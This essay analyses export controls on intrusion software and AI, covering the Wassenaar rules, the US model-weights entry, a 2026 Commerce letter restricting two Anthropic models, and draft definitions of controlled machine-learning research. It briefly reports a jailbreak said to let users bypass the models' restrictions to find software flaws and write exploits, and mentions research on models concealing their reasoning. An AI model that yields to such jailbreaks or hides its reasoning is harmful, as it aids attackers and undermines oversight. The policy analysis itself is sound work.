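Hacking Team's experience shows how much the effect of the intrusion-software controls depends on the licensing office. In late 2014 the Italian government halted the company's exports over human-rights concerns, then relented after the company lobbied it. In 2015 it gave Hacking Team a global licence, which let the company sell to dozens of countries without separate approval for each. It revoked that licence in spring 2016, so the company had to apply for each sale outside the EU. By then the leak of its client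 list had embarrassed Italy, and an Italian student, Giulio Regeni, had been murdered in Egypt, where Hacking Team had a customer. The Wassenaar entry that made the licence necessary was in force both when Italy granted it and when Italy revoked it.

The company stayed in business. A new owner renamed it Memento Labs in 2019, and in 2025 the security firm Kaspersky traced spyware used in attacks in Russia to it. FinFisher, however, closed in 2022 while under criminal investigation. The following year, Munich prosecutors charged four of its former managers with supplying spyware to Turkey without an export licence, allegedly through a Bulgarian company. The FinFisher case is the best evidence that the controls can hurt a vendor, though the investigation began only after activists filed a complaint.

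Other vendors spread themselves across borders. Intellexa, which sells the Predator spyware, had related companies in Greece, Ireland, Hungary and North Macedonia. Its founder moved operations from Cyprus to Greece after Cypriot police began investigating his surveillance van, so export licensing was not the reason for the move. Licensing did not stop the group from selling from Greece, whose government acknowledged in 2022 that it had licensed exports of Predator to Madagascar.

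Israel is not a Wassenaar member but copies the lists into its own law. According to Hinck, it tried to define intrusion software more rigorously in early 2016, then substantially reduced its licence requirements a few months later. In November 2021 BIS put the Israeli spyware maker NSO Group on its Entity List, which restricts exports of American goods, software and technology to named organisations. The listing did not require BIS to decide what counts as intrusion software.

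### The European rules of 2021

The EU also added a control based on use in its revised dual-use regulation, Regulation 2021/821, which took effect in September 2021. The regulation defines cyber-surveillance items as items specially designed for covert surveillance of people by monitoring or extracting data from information systems. Even if such an item is not on a control list, an exporter needs a licence for it once a national authority has warned that the buyer may use it for internal repression or serious violations of human rights. Exporters who learn of such a use through their own checks must tell the authority.

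A new kind of spyware can therefore fall under the rule before diplomats agree on a technical description of it. A company that sells patching tools is unlikely to be affected, because its products are not meant for covert surveillance. The weakness is that somebody has to know or suspect what the buyer intends, and a secret police force is unlikely to disclose that it plans to use the software for repression. The regulation also requires yearly public reporting on licence applications for cyber-surveillance items and the decisions on them, which should eventually provide better evidence than journalists could collect in 2017.

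### Tolerable or misdirected

People who worked on the repair generally thought it had succeeded. Moussouris called the 2017 text a victory "not of perfection, but of progress". She had worried that, under the old wording, defenders responding to a fast-moving attack such as the WannaCry worm might have to wait days or weeks for licences. Langevin and Rob Joyce, the White House cybersecurity coordinator, also praised the changes. When BIS published its rule in 2021, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo called it "appropriately tailored", as quoted in HSToday's *Commerce Department Tightens Export Controls on Items Used in Surveillance* (2021).

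The fall from nearly 300 comments to 12 supports them, at least for research. The evidence is imperfect because some critics may have tired of the subject after six years, and the number of comments doesn't measure how many researchers quietly avoid foreign colleagues because they find the rule confusing. But large security companies that expected in 2015 to need thousands of licences had good reason to complain again if they still expected to need them.

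EFF thought the 2013 definitions were too vague to implement in any form without seriously discouraging security research. After the 2017 amendments, Hinck noted that the broad definition might still cover legitimate tools used for neither disclosure nor incident response. The exclusions and ACE have addressed much of this concern about research. They do not address human-rights groups' concern about spyware, because an exclusion for defenders does not make a licensing office refuse a sale. Officials in Italy and Greece had the power to block exports to repressive governments but approved some of them.

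## Attempts to bring AI under the technology definitions

BIS began looking for a way to control AI while it was still working on its intrusion-software rule. It started in November 2018 with a list of whole research fields. By June 2026 the Commerce Department was naming two commercial models in a private letter to the company that made them.

### The research fields listed in 2018

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 told the government to identify and control "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. That November, BIS asked the public to help identify the emerging ones. Its notice listed fourteen broad categories, such as biotechnology, robotics and quantum computing. The AI and machine learning category included deep learning, reinforcement learning, computer vision, speech processing and natural language processing. Some examples were ordinary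 applications, such as machine translation, scheduling and game playing.

The notice was only a call for comment and imposed no licence requirements. BIS also wrote that it did not want to extend its jurisdiction to fundamental research. BIS still received more than 200 comments, and many of the companies and universities that replied were alarmed. They argued that the categories were far too broad, that much of the technology was already available abroad, and that controls imposed by the United States alone would push research and talent to other countries.

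The critics had good reason to worry about the headings, because a field of research has no performance level for the "required" test to measure. An entry for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, could have covered anything peculiar to that method, including a toy company's unpublished routine for a robot that stacks blocks. BIS never turned the list of AI fields into controls.

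### Software for analysing satellite images

The one AI control that soon followed was extremely narrow. In January 2020 BIS used its temporary 0Y521 series to list software specially designed to train a deep convolutional neural network, a kind of model suited to images, to analyse geospatial imagery such as satellite pictures. The entry, 0D521, covered a program only if it did all of the following:

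- gave users a graphical interface for marking objects, such as vehicles or houses, to collect examples of what to look for and what to ignore
- made the examples of the target more uniform in scale, colour and rotation
- trained the network on the examples
- used the trained network to find the object in other images by matching rotational patterns.

Exporters needed a licence for every country except Canada. An entry in this series lapses after a year unless BIS extends it, and BIS extended this one in January 2021 and January 2022.

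An engineer could check a program against this list in a few minutes, which nobody could have done with "computer vision". But the entry was easy to avoid, because it did not cover an analyst who trained the same network with a plain script and no graphical interface. BIS also added no matching technology entry, so a confidential paper on better ways to train image networks remained EAR99.

### ECCN 4E091 and the weights of closed models

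Five years later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to control the most capable general-purpose models. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, created entry 4E091 for model weights. JD Supra quotes the entry as covering the "parameters" of an AI model trained with 10^26 or more "operations".

About 20,000 H200 chips doing 16-bit arithmetic at 40 per cent of their theoretical speed would need almost five months to do that amount of computing.

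BIS said it chose weights because a model's architecture and supporting code are often public, or a rival can reconstruct them more easily than it can train new weights. It also said that someone who steals the weights can copy them and send them anywhere instantly. BIS cited intelligence assessments that advanced models could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction and could support powerful cyberattacks.

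There were two main exemptions. The first was for open-weight models, whose developers let anyone download the weights. BIS described this exemption as consistent with its general practice, since published information is outside the EAR. The second was for closed models weaker than the best open-weight model, even if their training had used more than 10^26 operations.

Suppose a company had trained a closed model with 2 × 10^26 operations, and no open model was as powerful. The company would have needed a licence or an exception to store the weights in Brazil. If another laboratory had then posted a stronger model online for anyone to download, the entry would have stopped covering the company's weights without any action by BIS. This spared companies from having to protect models weaker than those freely available. It also meant that a foreign laboratory could end the controls on American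 models by publishing a stronger one.

The rule required a licence to export the weights that remained covered to any destination, and BIS would review applications with a presumption of denial, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). A licence exception let companies headquartered in the United States or 18 allied places, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, export without applying for a licence if they met its conditions. The law firm King & Spalding noted that the controls also applied to weights produced abroad on advanced chips made with US technology.

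The threshold measured how much computation went into training a model, not what the model could do. A company that learned to train the same model with a quarter of the computation could have reduced the total from 2 × 10^26 operations to 5 × 10^25, which was below the threshold. Entry 4E091 would not have required a licence for the training method either, because it covered only the model's parameters.

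BIS also stated that the rule imposed "no new restrictions" on people abroad using even the most advanced models through apps and application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program send requests to another.

### A rule that nobody enforced

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days before the deadline, the Commerce Department, now under President Trump, announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. The department called the rule's policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive".

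The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect a year after the announcement. It also concluded that the decision not to enforce the rule was itself a rule, which the Commerce Department should have submitted to Congress.

BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). BIS had earlier described the rulemaking as rescinding parts of the Diffusion Rule.

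On 19 November 2026, in its rule on remote access to chips, the Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded the regulations that had implemented the Diffusion Rule and confirmed that it had never enforced them. Morrison Foerster lists 4E091, the entry for model weights, among the provisions removed. Some of the Diffusion Rule survived, including an exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of the controls on foreign-made chips. The weights entry had been in the regulations for 22 months, but nobody ever had to comply with it, so there is no evidence of how well its threshold or exemptions would have worked.

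### The letter to Anthropic

According to *Washington Pulled the Plug on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models* (Paganini, 2026), Anthropic received a letter on 12 June 2026 from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who had drafted it with BIS officials. The letter was about the company's two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, "Until further notice, you must submit an application for an individually-validated license". The company had to do so before any export, re-export or transfer of the models within a foreign country, including deemed exports. He warned of civil and criminal penalties. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reported these details from a copy of the letter seen by Bloomberg News.

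This was an is-informed letter, in which BIS tells one company that it now needs a licence for specific transactions. The department uses such letters fairly regularly, often to stop sales of chips or chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains. The government does not publish them. The letter to Anthropic was unusual because it covered every foreign national, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic.

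Lutnick cited two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was a section of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was section 744.22(b) of the EAR. It lets BIS require a licence for any item subject to the regulations if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

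Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality at short notice, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone worldwide. US citizens lost access too, although the licence requirement did not formally apply to them.

### What the government and the company said

The dispute began with a jailbreak, a method of getting a model to ignore its safety restrictions. Mayer Brown, citing public reports, writes that an American company had told senior officials that researchers could bypass the models' restrictions. The jailbreak could have let users get the models to find unknown software flaws and write working exploits.

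A senior administration official blamed Anthropic's response to the vulnerabilities, saying the company's "recklessness" had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Lutnick did not give this explanation in his letter or identify the military-intelligence use that worried him.

Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models shared them. It also objected that the decision lacked transparency and clear technical evidence.

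The government published no technical evaluation, so outsiders could not judge who was right about the jailbreak. Just Security reported unproven speculation that officials had singled out Anthropic, which the Department of War had designated a supply-chain risk in February.

Four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick for the evidence on 18 June. They asked whether other models had the same capability, whether the department had tested them against the same standard, and whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem first (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the 2018 Act requires for identifying emerging technologies. One of the four, Ted Lieu, had signed the 2015 congressional objection to BIS's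 intrusion-software draft.

### Eighteen days

The government relaxed the licence requirement in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, that there were now "appropriate safeguards" for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. The requirement no longer applied to organisations named in an annex or to their foreign employees. Mayer Brown says the exemption also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

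Anthropic described the approved users as US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 stayed under the original requirement. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick mentioned an evaluation of "diversion risks" and Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases, but did not elaborate. He also reserved the right to change the requirements if circumstances changed, according to Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*.

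On 30 June, Anthropic announced that the department had lifted the controls on both models and that the company would begin restoring access the next day (post quoted in Willison, 2026). Fox Business reported that the department lifted the controls after a review of national security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

By then a customer, the American litigation-software company Legion LegalTech, had sued. Legion had built its platform on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada. It filed its complaint in federal court in Washington on 23 June, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). Legion asked the judge to vacate the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction against enforcement (The Next Web, 2026). It argued, among other things, that the department had exceeded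 its powers under the Export Control Reform Act (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US*, 2026).

Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access. Diana Shutzer, one of its lawyers, said the case had been about whether an agency could shut off AI infrastructure "without warning, without evidence, and without process" (Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*). No court ruled on the letter, so the department could send a similar one to another company, which would have no judgment to rely on.

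### Whether a model is technology

Most legal commentators thought the department was stretching its powers. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called the letter an unprecedented use of export control law, because it applied rules on transferring technology to the mere use of a model.

An item can be subject to the EAR as a commodity, software or technology. The category matters because only the release of technology or source code can be a deemed export. If the model Fable 5 is compiled software, giving it to a foreign national in the United States is not a deemed export.

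BIS's own statements are inconsistent on whether AI models are technology. In the Diffusion Rule, it described them as "software programs" but put their weights in a technology entry. Mayer Brown writes that if the letter treated the models themselves, rather than their weights or source code, as the controlled item, it was the first time the department had done so. The word "models" has been in the EAR's definition of technology since at least 1996 and was not written with systems like Fable 5 in mind.

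Technology must also be necessary for developing, producing or using some item. Mayer Brown points out that the letter never identified the items for which Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were necessary or "required". The department did not strictly have to meet the "required" test, which applies to control list entries, because section 744.22(b) can also cover unlisted items. But to call the models technology, it still had to explain what they were necessary for.

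The law professor Alan Rozenshtein suggested that individual answers from a model might be technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* discusses his idea. The intrusion-software entries give the clearest example. If a foreign user asks a model how to get past a computer's address randomisation and the model explains a new and reliable method, the explanation might be technology for developing intrusion software under 4E001.c, and the user has certainly received it. If the model wrote only the exploit, no entry would cover it, because intrusion software itself is not on the list.

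This theory would at least tie the control to knowledge that the EAR already cover. But a company would have to check each answer, and an answer that helps someone fix a flaw might fall under the exclusion for vulnerability disclosure. The theory also does not match Lutnick's letter, which restricted the two models as a whole and did not mention particular answers.

GAO found that 4E091 was still in the regulations in June 2026, so the Harvard Law Review essay is not quite right to say that the entry was unavailable because BIS had rescinded the Diffusion Rule in May 2025. However, the department had promised not to enforce it. The entry also would not have helped much, because it covered transfers of weights and the department wanted to stop people using the models.

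### Whether answering a prompt is a release

A Fable 5 user sends a prompt to a data centre and gets an answer back, but never receives the model's weights, architecture or source code. To call this a deemed export, the department would have to show that the exchange reveals the model's technology and so counts as a release.

That is difficult because BIS does not count theoretical access as a release. The Harvard Law Review essay concludes that treating a prompt and its answer as a release is "a considerable stretch", and that without a release the department had no authority over foreign users inside the United States.

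Unlike its customers, some of Anthropic's foreign engineers work directly with the weights. Both Rozenshtein and the Harvard Law Review essay consider access to weights much closer to an ordinary release of technology. The department therefore had a better argument for restricting a few employees than millions of customers.

The essay also considers a possible reply from the department based on distillation, which means training one model on another's answers to huge numbers of questions. Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek do this. The department could argue that if users can extract a model's abilities this way, giving them access amounts to giving them the model.

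But the EAR already deal with a similar case. The deemed export rule does not cover object code, even though a skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct source code from it. The comparison is imperfect because sending object code abroad is still an export. A company that answers a prompt from Toronto also sends something abroad, but it sends the answer rather than the model.

The distillation argument could also help a company avoid the controls. If every user receives the model's technology, a company that sells access to anyone who wants it might claim to have published that technology, which would put the technology outside the EAR. The Harvard Law Review essay considers the exclusion for published software a plausible defence for Anthropic. The defence seems weak if the model never leaves the data centre, because Anthropic has not given anyone a copy. Restrictions on what customers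 may do with the model's answers would weaken it further.

### What BIS had said about the cloud

Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which BIS took the view that running software remotely is not in itself an export. Companies that sell software over the internet had relied on these opinions for years, and the opinions were still on the bureau's website when Lutnick sent his letter.

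The Remote Access Security Act, a bill then pending in Congress, would have changed this by authorising BIS to regulate remote access to items subject to the EAR. Mayer Brown treats the bill as a sign that BIS lacked the power Lutnick was claiming, since its sponsors would otherwise have had no need to propose it. That inference is reasonable but not strong, because legislators sometimes propose bills to settle a doubt, and a court would look first at the law Congress had already passed. The bill matters more for future cases, because it would give BIS an express power over access instead of leaving it to argue about the word "release".

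The security argument for such a power is sensible. If a model can find an unknown flaw in an electric utility's software, a foreign intelligence service can benefit with only an account, without having the weights. The EAR's definitions mostly concern acquiring an item or learning how to make one, whereas this danger comes from using a service.

### A military-intelligence rule for the whole world

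Even if using a model were an export, the department would have had to justify the letter's scope. Section 744.22 concerns military-intelligence users in a defined group of countries, but the letter applied to all foreign persons, including civilians in other countries. Mayer Brown thought that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department a factual basis for worrying about foreign spies, but it found no precedent for requiring a licence for every foreign person on that basis.

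The department could have argued that a spy can open an account from anywhere, so a ban limited to China and Russia would be easy to evade. BIS used similar reasoning to justify the Diffusion Rule's worldwide requirement. But it published that requirement in a rule, asked for comments and gave companies four months to prepare.

The sanctions laws would not have been easier to use. The Treasury already restricts some cloud services to Russia under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. But that Act bars the President from restricting "informational materials", and Legion had argued that the term covered Fable 5 and its answers.

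Mayer Brown suggested that BIS could use a more ordinary method in the future, publishing a temporary 0Y521 entry once it knows which technical features concern it, as it did for the satellite-imagery software. Other companies could then see whether their models were covered. They could not do this with the letter, because it defined the controlled items by brand name and gave no technical criteria.

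The department can also influence releases without relying on a definition. Ten days before the letter, President Trump signed an executive order on voluntary cooperation between AI companies and the government. On the day of the partial relief, OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor. OpenAI did this at the government's request and called the arrangement a short-term step.

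### Remote access to chips

The public rule on remote access that BIS wrote in November 2026 regulates access to computing power. Exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know the chips will supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo.

A Chinese company that rents 1,000 H200s in a Malaysian data centre would exceed the rule's limit of 12 million TPP, because the chips' combined TPP is about 15.8 million. Renting 500 chips in each of two data centres would not avoid the limit if the operator has linked the two to work as one, because BIS adds their chips together. The rule also applies if the data centre bought the chips for other customers and took on the Chinese company later. Data centres that already had such customers got 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule exempts commercial recommender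 systems, such as those that choose what a shopper or social media user sees.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), states that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. Morrison Foerster considers some of its claims about the legality of earlier data-centre arrangements contestable. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027.

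The new licence requirement has a firmer legal basis than the Anthropic letter in one respect, because it applies to exports and transfers of chips, which are listed items with measurable performance. BIS therefore did not have to show that renting a chip reveals how to make it. The same approach would not have worked against Fable 5, because the government was worried about what foreign users could do with a model running on American computers.

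None of the measures since 2018 has controlled AI training methods or research results as such. In June 2026, for example, a foreign engineer at Anthropic could not use Fable 5 without a licence. But the letter did not prohibit an American colleague from telling her how to train a better model, as long as he gave her no access to either of the two models and no control list entry covered what he said.

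## Drafting and testing a definition of controlled machine-learning research

No US export rule defines AI research that people may not do or share, so anyone drafting such a definition has to start from proposals. The most detailed is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley organisation that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the text of the treaty and notes on each article.

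### What Article VIII would restrict

Most of the agreement concerns computing power. It prohibits training runs of more than 10^24 operations, requires approval for runs of more than 10^22, and confines any chip cluster more powerful than 16 H100s to monitored facilities. Article VIII also restricts research, including research that needs very little computing power.

It applies to research that "would materially advance toward ASI or undermine verification of compliance" with the agreement. ASI is artificial superintelligence, which the agreement defines as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Article VIII lists four kinds of restricted research:

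- methods for training general-purpose AI that would significantly increase its capabilities toward superintelligence, or dramatically reduce the computing resources it needs
- methods for training AI outside monitored facilities or evading the limits on training runs
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

A Research Controls division would sort restricted research into two classes. Governments would monitor "controlled" research and let the division review it, and they would prevent "prohibited" research. In his 2026 paper on verification, Scher calls prohibited research "banned". Both classes count as controlled machine-learning research in the broader sense.

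Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States could enforce Article VIII partly through existing law, and they cite the deemed-export rule as a precedent. The rule shows that a government can regulate a conversation inside its own borders, but two American researchers could develop a prohibited method together without breaking it.

The ITAR restricted exports but left Americans free to write and use ciphers at home, so the notes' claim that it prevented the wider private development and use of cryptography until 1996 is too strong. The Atomic Energy Act is a closer precedent because it can make information secret even when a private person created it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has settled whether this is constitutional.

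Scher (2026) calls the Wassenaar Arrangement's 2013 addition of controls related to intrusion software the closest precedent for multilateral export controls on a category of software. He is discussing controls on the spread of AI models that can do AI research, not on the research itself. The comparison is loose even for models, because the Wassenaar states controlled the tools and knowledge behind intrusion software but not the software itself.

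### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a domestic ban on artificial superintelligence in September 2026. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence to include any AI system that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks. The bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set rules, and violators could face up to 20 years in prison. Companies would have to submit plans to the agency before developing a model and get its approval before releasing one to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

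The bill's main prohibitions apply to AI systems. According to the text quoted in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics". The first is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. These provisions would affect research indirectly. For example, a mathematician could prove a theorem about training without developing a system, but testing the theorem by training a model with one of the six traits would count as developing a prohibited system.

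Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems. However, Reason points out that the sponsors said today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI", which would make those models illegal under the bill. That argument is persuasive if the sponsors described the models correctly. In November Casar called for a narrower bill against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI. Its drafters would have to define that term, which the current bill mentions once without defining it.

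### Doing, sharing or publishing

Drafters first have to choose which acts to regulate. Export controls mostly regulate sharing, whereas a halt also has to stop people from doing the research.

Article VIII requires governments to prevent prohibited research and forbids them to help with it or share it, including by funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing it. Scher and colleagues made the list long because a company in one country might hire someone in a second country to operate chips in a third. Each government would then be responsible for stopping its part of the project.

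Article VIII has no exception for information that is already public. A lecturer who wanted to teach the transformer, the design behind most language models, would have to rely on the Research Controls division not to classify it as prohibited. A safer text would cover only results obtained after a fixed date.

Putting each act in a separate clause would also help. In the United States, a ban on running an experiment would probably be easier to defend than a ban on explaining the result, which restricts speech. If a court struck down the clause on publishing, the clause on experiments could survive.

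The drafter must also specify who is responsible for research that an AI system does. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement takes effect. If a company leaves AI agents to improve its code overnight and they find a better training method that no employee asked for, a rule against knowingly doing restricted research might not apply to anyone. The drafter could avoid this by making the company that operates the agents responsible for checking and reporting what they find.

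### What to measure

US export officials usually start with an item, such as a chip, and then control the knowledge needed to make it. Article VIII starts with superintelligence, which nobody has built, so two experts could agree that a method makes training 30 per cent cheaper and still disagree about whether it is a step toward a machine that could destroy humanity.

The Sanders-Casar bill uses traits of systems, which evaluators can at least try to test. ECCN 4E091, the abandoned US entry for model weights, used the number of operations in a training run, which is easier to measure, but the number needed falls as training becomes more efficient.

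For research on training, a better measure is how much computation a method needs to reach a given test score, compared with a reference method. It applies directly to the method that 4E091 would have missed, which needs less computation. But researchers know this only after they have done the experiment. Scher and colleagues have a similar difficulty with training runs. They would prefer to limit runs by the capabilities of the finished model, but nobody can confidently predict those in advance.

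For runs above 10^22 operations, the proposed agreement uses a list of approved techniques, which avoids much of the problem. Inspectors would check the training code against the list and refuse anything not on it, so they could exclude a new optimiser without knowing how much it helps. This is a good solution for large runs, but it does not specify which small experiments are allowed.

### Linking words

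A definition also needs wording that links the research to what the drafter has chosen to measure. "Required" covers only the information peculiarly responsible for a result, while "specially designed" depends more on what the makers intended. "Could lead to", in the Sanders-Casar bill, is much broader, because almost any advance in computing could lead to superintelligence if enough other things also happened.

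Article VIII relies on words of degree, including "materially", "significantly" and "dramatically". A method that cuts training computation by 30 per cent probably does not reduce it "dramatically", so the text appears to allow it. But Scher and colleagues write in their notes that the prohibition needs to cover "all research that might make AIs more efficient to train", which would seem to include this method.

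The notes and Article VIII also differ on inference, which means running a finished model. The notes count better inference algorithms as progress that the agreement must stop, while Article VIII's list mentions only training methods. The article's general words about advancing toward superintelligence could still cover an inference method, but its inventor would have to guess whether they do.

A numerical threshold would be clearer, but researchers could pass it by combining lawful methods. If the rule applied only to methods that cut computation by half or more, a method that saved 30 per cent would be lawful. Two independent savings of 30 per cent would together leave only 49 per cent of the original computation. A regulator could add up the improvements made by one company, but could hardly blame either of two university groups for what the other had published.

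### Exclusions

Article VIII does not restrict research on specific applications, such as medical diagnostics, drug discovery and climate modelling, as long as it does not advance general capabilities. A hospital team that trains a model to read X-rays could easily decide that its work is allowed. A team with a new way to train protein models on less data might find this harder, because the technique could work equally well for language models and nobody would know until someone tried it.

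The examples do not include safety research, even though Scher and colleagues want the halt to last until researchers can make advanced AI safe. Article IV allows exceptions for safety evaluations, but only to the limits on training runs.

A drafter could add an exclusion that depends on the recipient and the purpose, like the one Wassenaar adopted in 2017 for vulnerability disclosure. For example, it could let a researcher share a restricted finding with the people responsible for a model's safety in order to make the model safer. The exclusion should go in the clause that imposes the restriction, not in a definition, where Wassenaar put its exclusions in 2013.

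### Who interprets and changes the text

Under the agreement, every participating country sends a representative to the Research Controls division. The division answers researchers' questions, interprets the categories and can change them. If waiting would create a security risk, the head of the agreement's technical body can change the boundaries of restricted research immediately. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. The council initially consists of the United States and China, and either can veto.

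This is much faster than Wassenaar, whose members took four years to repair the intrusion-software controls. But a project could also become illegal from one day to the next. Governments would have to impose penalties severe enough to deter people, and Scher thinks these could include prison. The text should therefore protect researchers who did the work while it was legal, and give them time to stop and report what they have.

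Article VIII also sets no deadline for answering a researcher's question, so an official can end a project by never replying. The drafter could let researchers proceed if they get no answer within, say, 20 working days, and let them challenge a refusal before a judge.

### Three candidate definitions

The following definitions apply these choices differently. In each, "general-purpose model" means a model that can do many unrelated tasks, such as a large language model.

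The efficiency test follows the EAR's use of "required":

> Controlled research is research that produces information required to train a general-purpose model to a listed test score with at least 25 per cent less computation than the best method published before this rule took effect. Information is required only if it is peculiarly responsible for the saving. Techniques that researchers use together are assessed as a group.

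The functional test follows the 2013 Wassenaar definition, which describes what software does inside a computer:

> Controlled research is the development of any method or software specially designed or modified to set the parameters of a general-purpose model, if it (a) reduces the computation needed for training or (b) enables the model to do something it could not do before.

The openness test follows the fundamental research exclusion:

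> Controlled research is research on general-purpose models, except to the extent that the researchers intend to publish the results and are free to do so.

### Five research projects

If the drafter wants a halt like the one Scher and colleagues propose, the definition should cover new methods that make general-purpose models cheaper to train or more capable, and exclude other research. A drafter who only wanted to keep new methods from a rival country would judge some of these projects differently.

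In the first project, a university group develops and plans to publish an optimiser that cuts training computation by 30 per cent. A halt would have to cover this work. The efficiency and functional tests both cover it, but the openness test exempts it because the group plans to publish.

The second project is in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. While looking for signs that a model conceals its reasoning, a team discovers that a third of the model's layers do almost nothing early in training, and that leaving them out at first saves 35 per cent of the computation. The team wants to publish everything. Ideally, the definition would control the faster training method but not the safety finding.

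None of the definitions achieves this. The efficiency test controls the finding that safety researchers need, because knowledge of which layers are idle is peculiarly responsible for the saving. The functional test doesn't control the finding, because the team designed its tools to inspect a model, not to train one. It does control the code for the faster method, but a competent engineer who had read the finding could write that code in an afternoon. The openness test controls neither the finding nor the code.

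In the third project, researchers build a benchmark, a set of tasks for measuring what models can do. They publish the scores and their methods but keep the questions secret so that developers cannot train models on them. A halt should allow this work, especially since Scher suggests that officials could test models for unexplained improvements that might reveal illegal research. Only the openness test gives the wrong result, because it would control the secret questions.

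In the fourth case, a student replicates an old paper on training language models and posts her code, which adds nothing to what laboratories can already do. The efficiency test does not control her work, because it compares methods with those published before the rule took effect. The functional test has no such baseline, so it controls her work because the code reduces the computation needed for training compared with even older methods.

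The fifth project is a company's secret recipe for post-training, the further training that follows a model's initial training on a large body of data. The recipe greatly improves the model's answers. The functional and openness tests cover it. The efficiency test probably does too, since the company could reach the old score with a smaller model, but an inspector might have to train several models to prove that. Without the definition's sentence about techniques used together, the company could divide the recipe into twenty small techniques and argue that none saves 25 per cent.

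The Corson panel's criteria for grey-area research give different results again. They probably leave both the optimiser and the interpretability project's faster training method free, because a rival could get the same benefit by using more chips or waiting a few months, and so would gain little military advantage. They cover the secret recipe if it has near-term military value and no foreign laboratory outside careful allied countries has an equivalent.

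| Project | Right result for a halt | Efficiency test | Functional test | Openness test | Corson criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimiser | Controlled | Controlled | Controlled | Missed | Probably missed |
| Interpretability result | Finding free, faster training controlled | Finding wrongly caught | Faster training missed in practice | Faster training missed | Faster training probably missed |
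| Benchmark | Free | Free | Free | Secret questions wrongly caught | Free |
| Replication | Free | Free | Wrongly caught | Free | Free |
| Post-training recipe | Controlled | Probably controlled | Controlled | Controlled | Controlled if it has near-term military value and rivals lack an equivalent |

The efficiency test produces the fewest errors, but it is hard to apply before an experiment. A chip designer can calculate a chip's performance from its design, but the university group could not know that its optimiser would save 30 per cent until it had trained some models, and by then it had done the research. Scher sees the same problem with asking researchers to register their plans in advance, because it is inherently difficult to predict what research will lead to.

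A workable law would probably need two rules. One would require people to register experiments meant to improve the training of general-purpose models. The other would apply the efficiency test to results before anyone shared them. The interpretability team would not have registered, because it was studying concealment. It could instead report its discovery through the secure system that Article IX of the agreement requires for accidental discoveries, and it should face no penalty for having made it.

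The law would also have to specify the size of the model, because the benefit of several important innovations differs between small and large training runs, according to research that Scher cites. The optimiser might save 30 per cent on a small model and only 10 per cent on a large one.

### Why publication is the hardest part

The openness test does not cover the optimiser because it comes from rules with a different aim. The EAR are meant to keep technology away from particular countries and people, which is impossible once a method is public. A halt is meant to keep everyone from getting better methods, and publishing a method makes it available to every laboratory at once.

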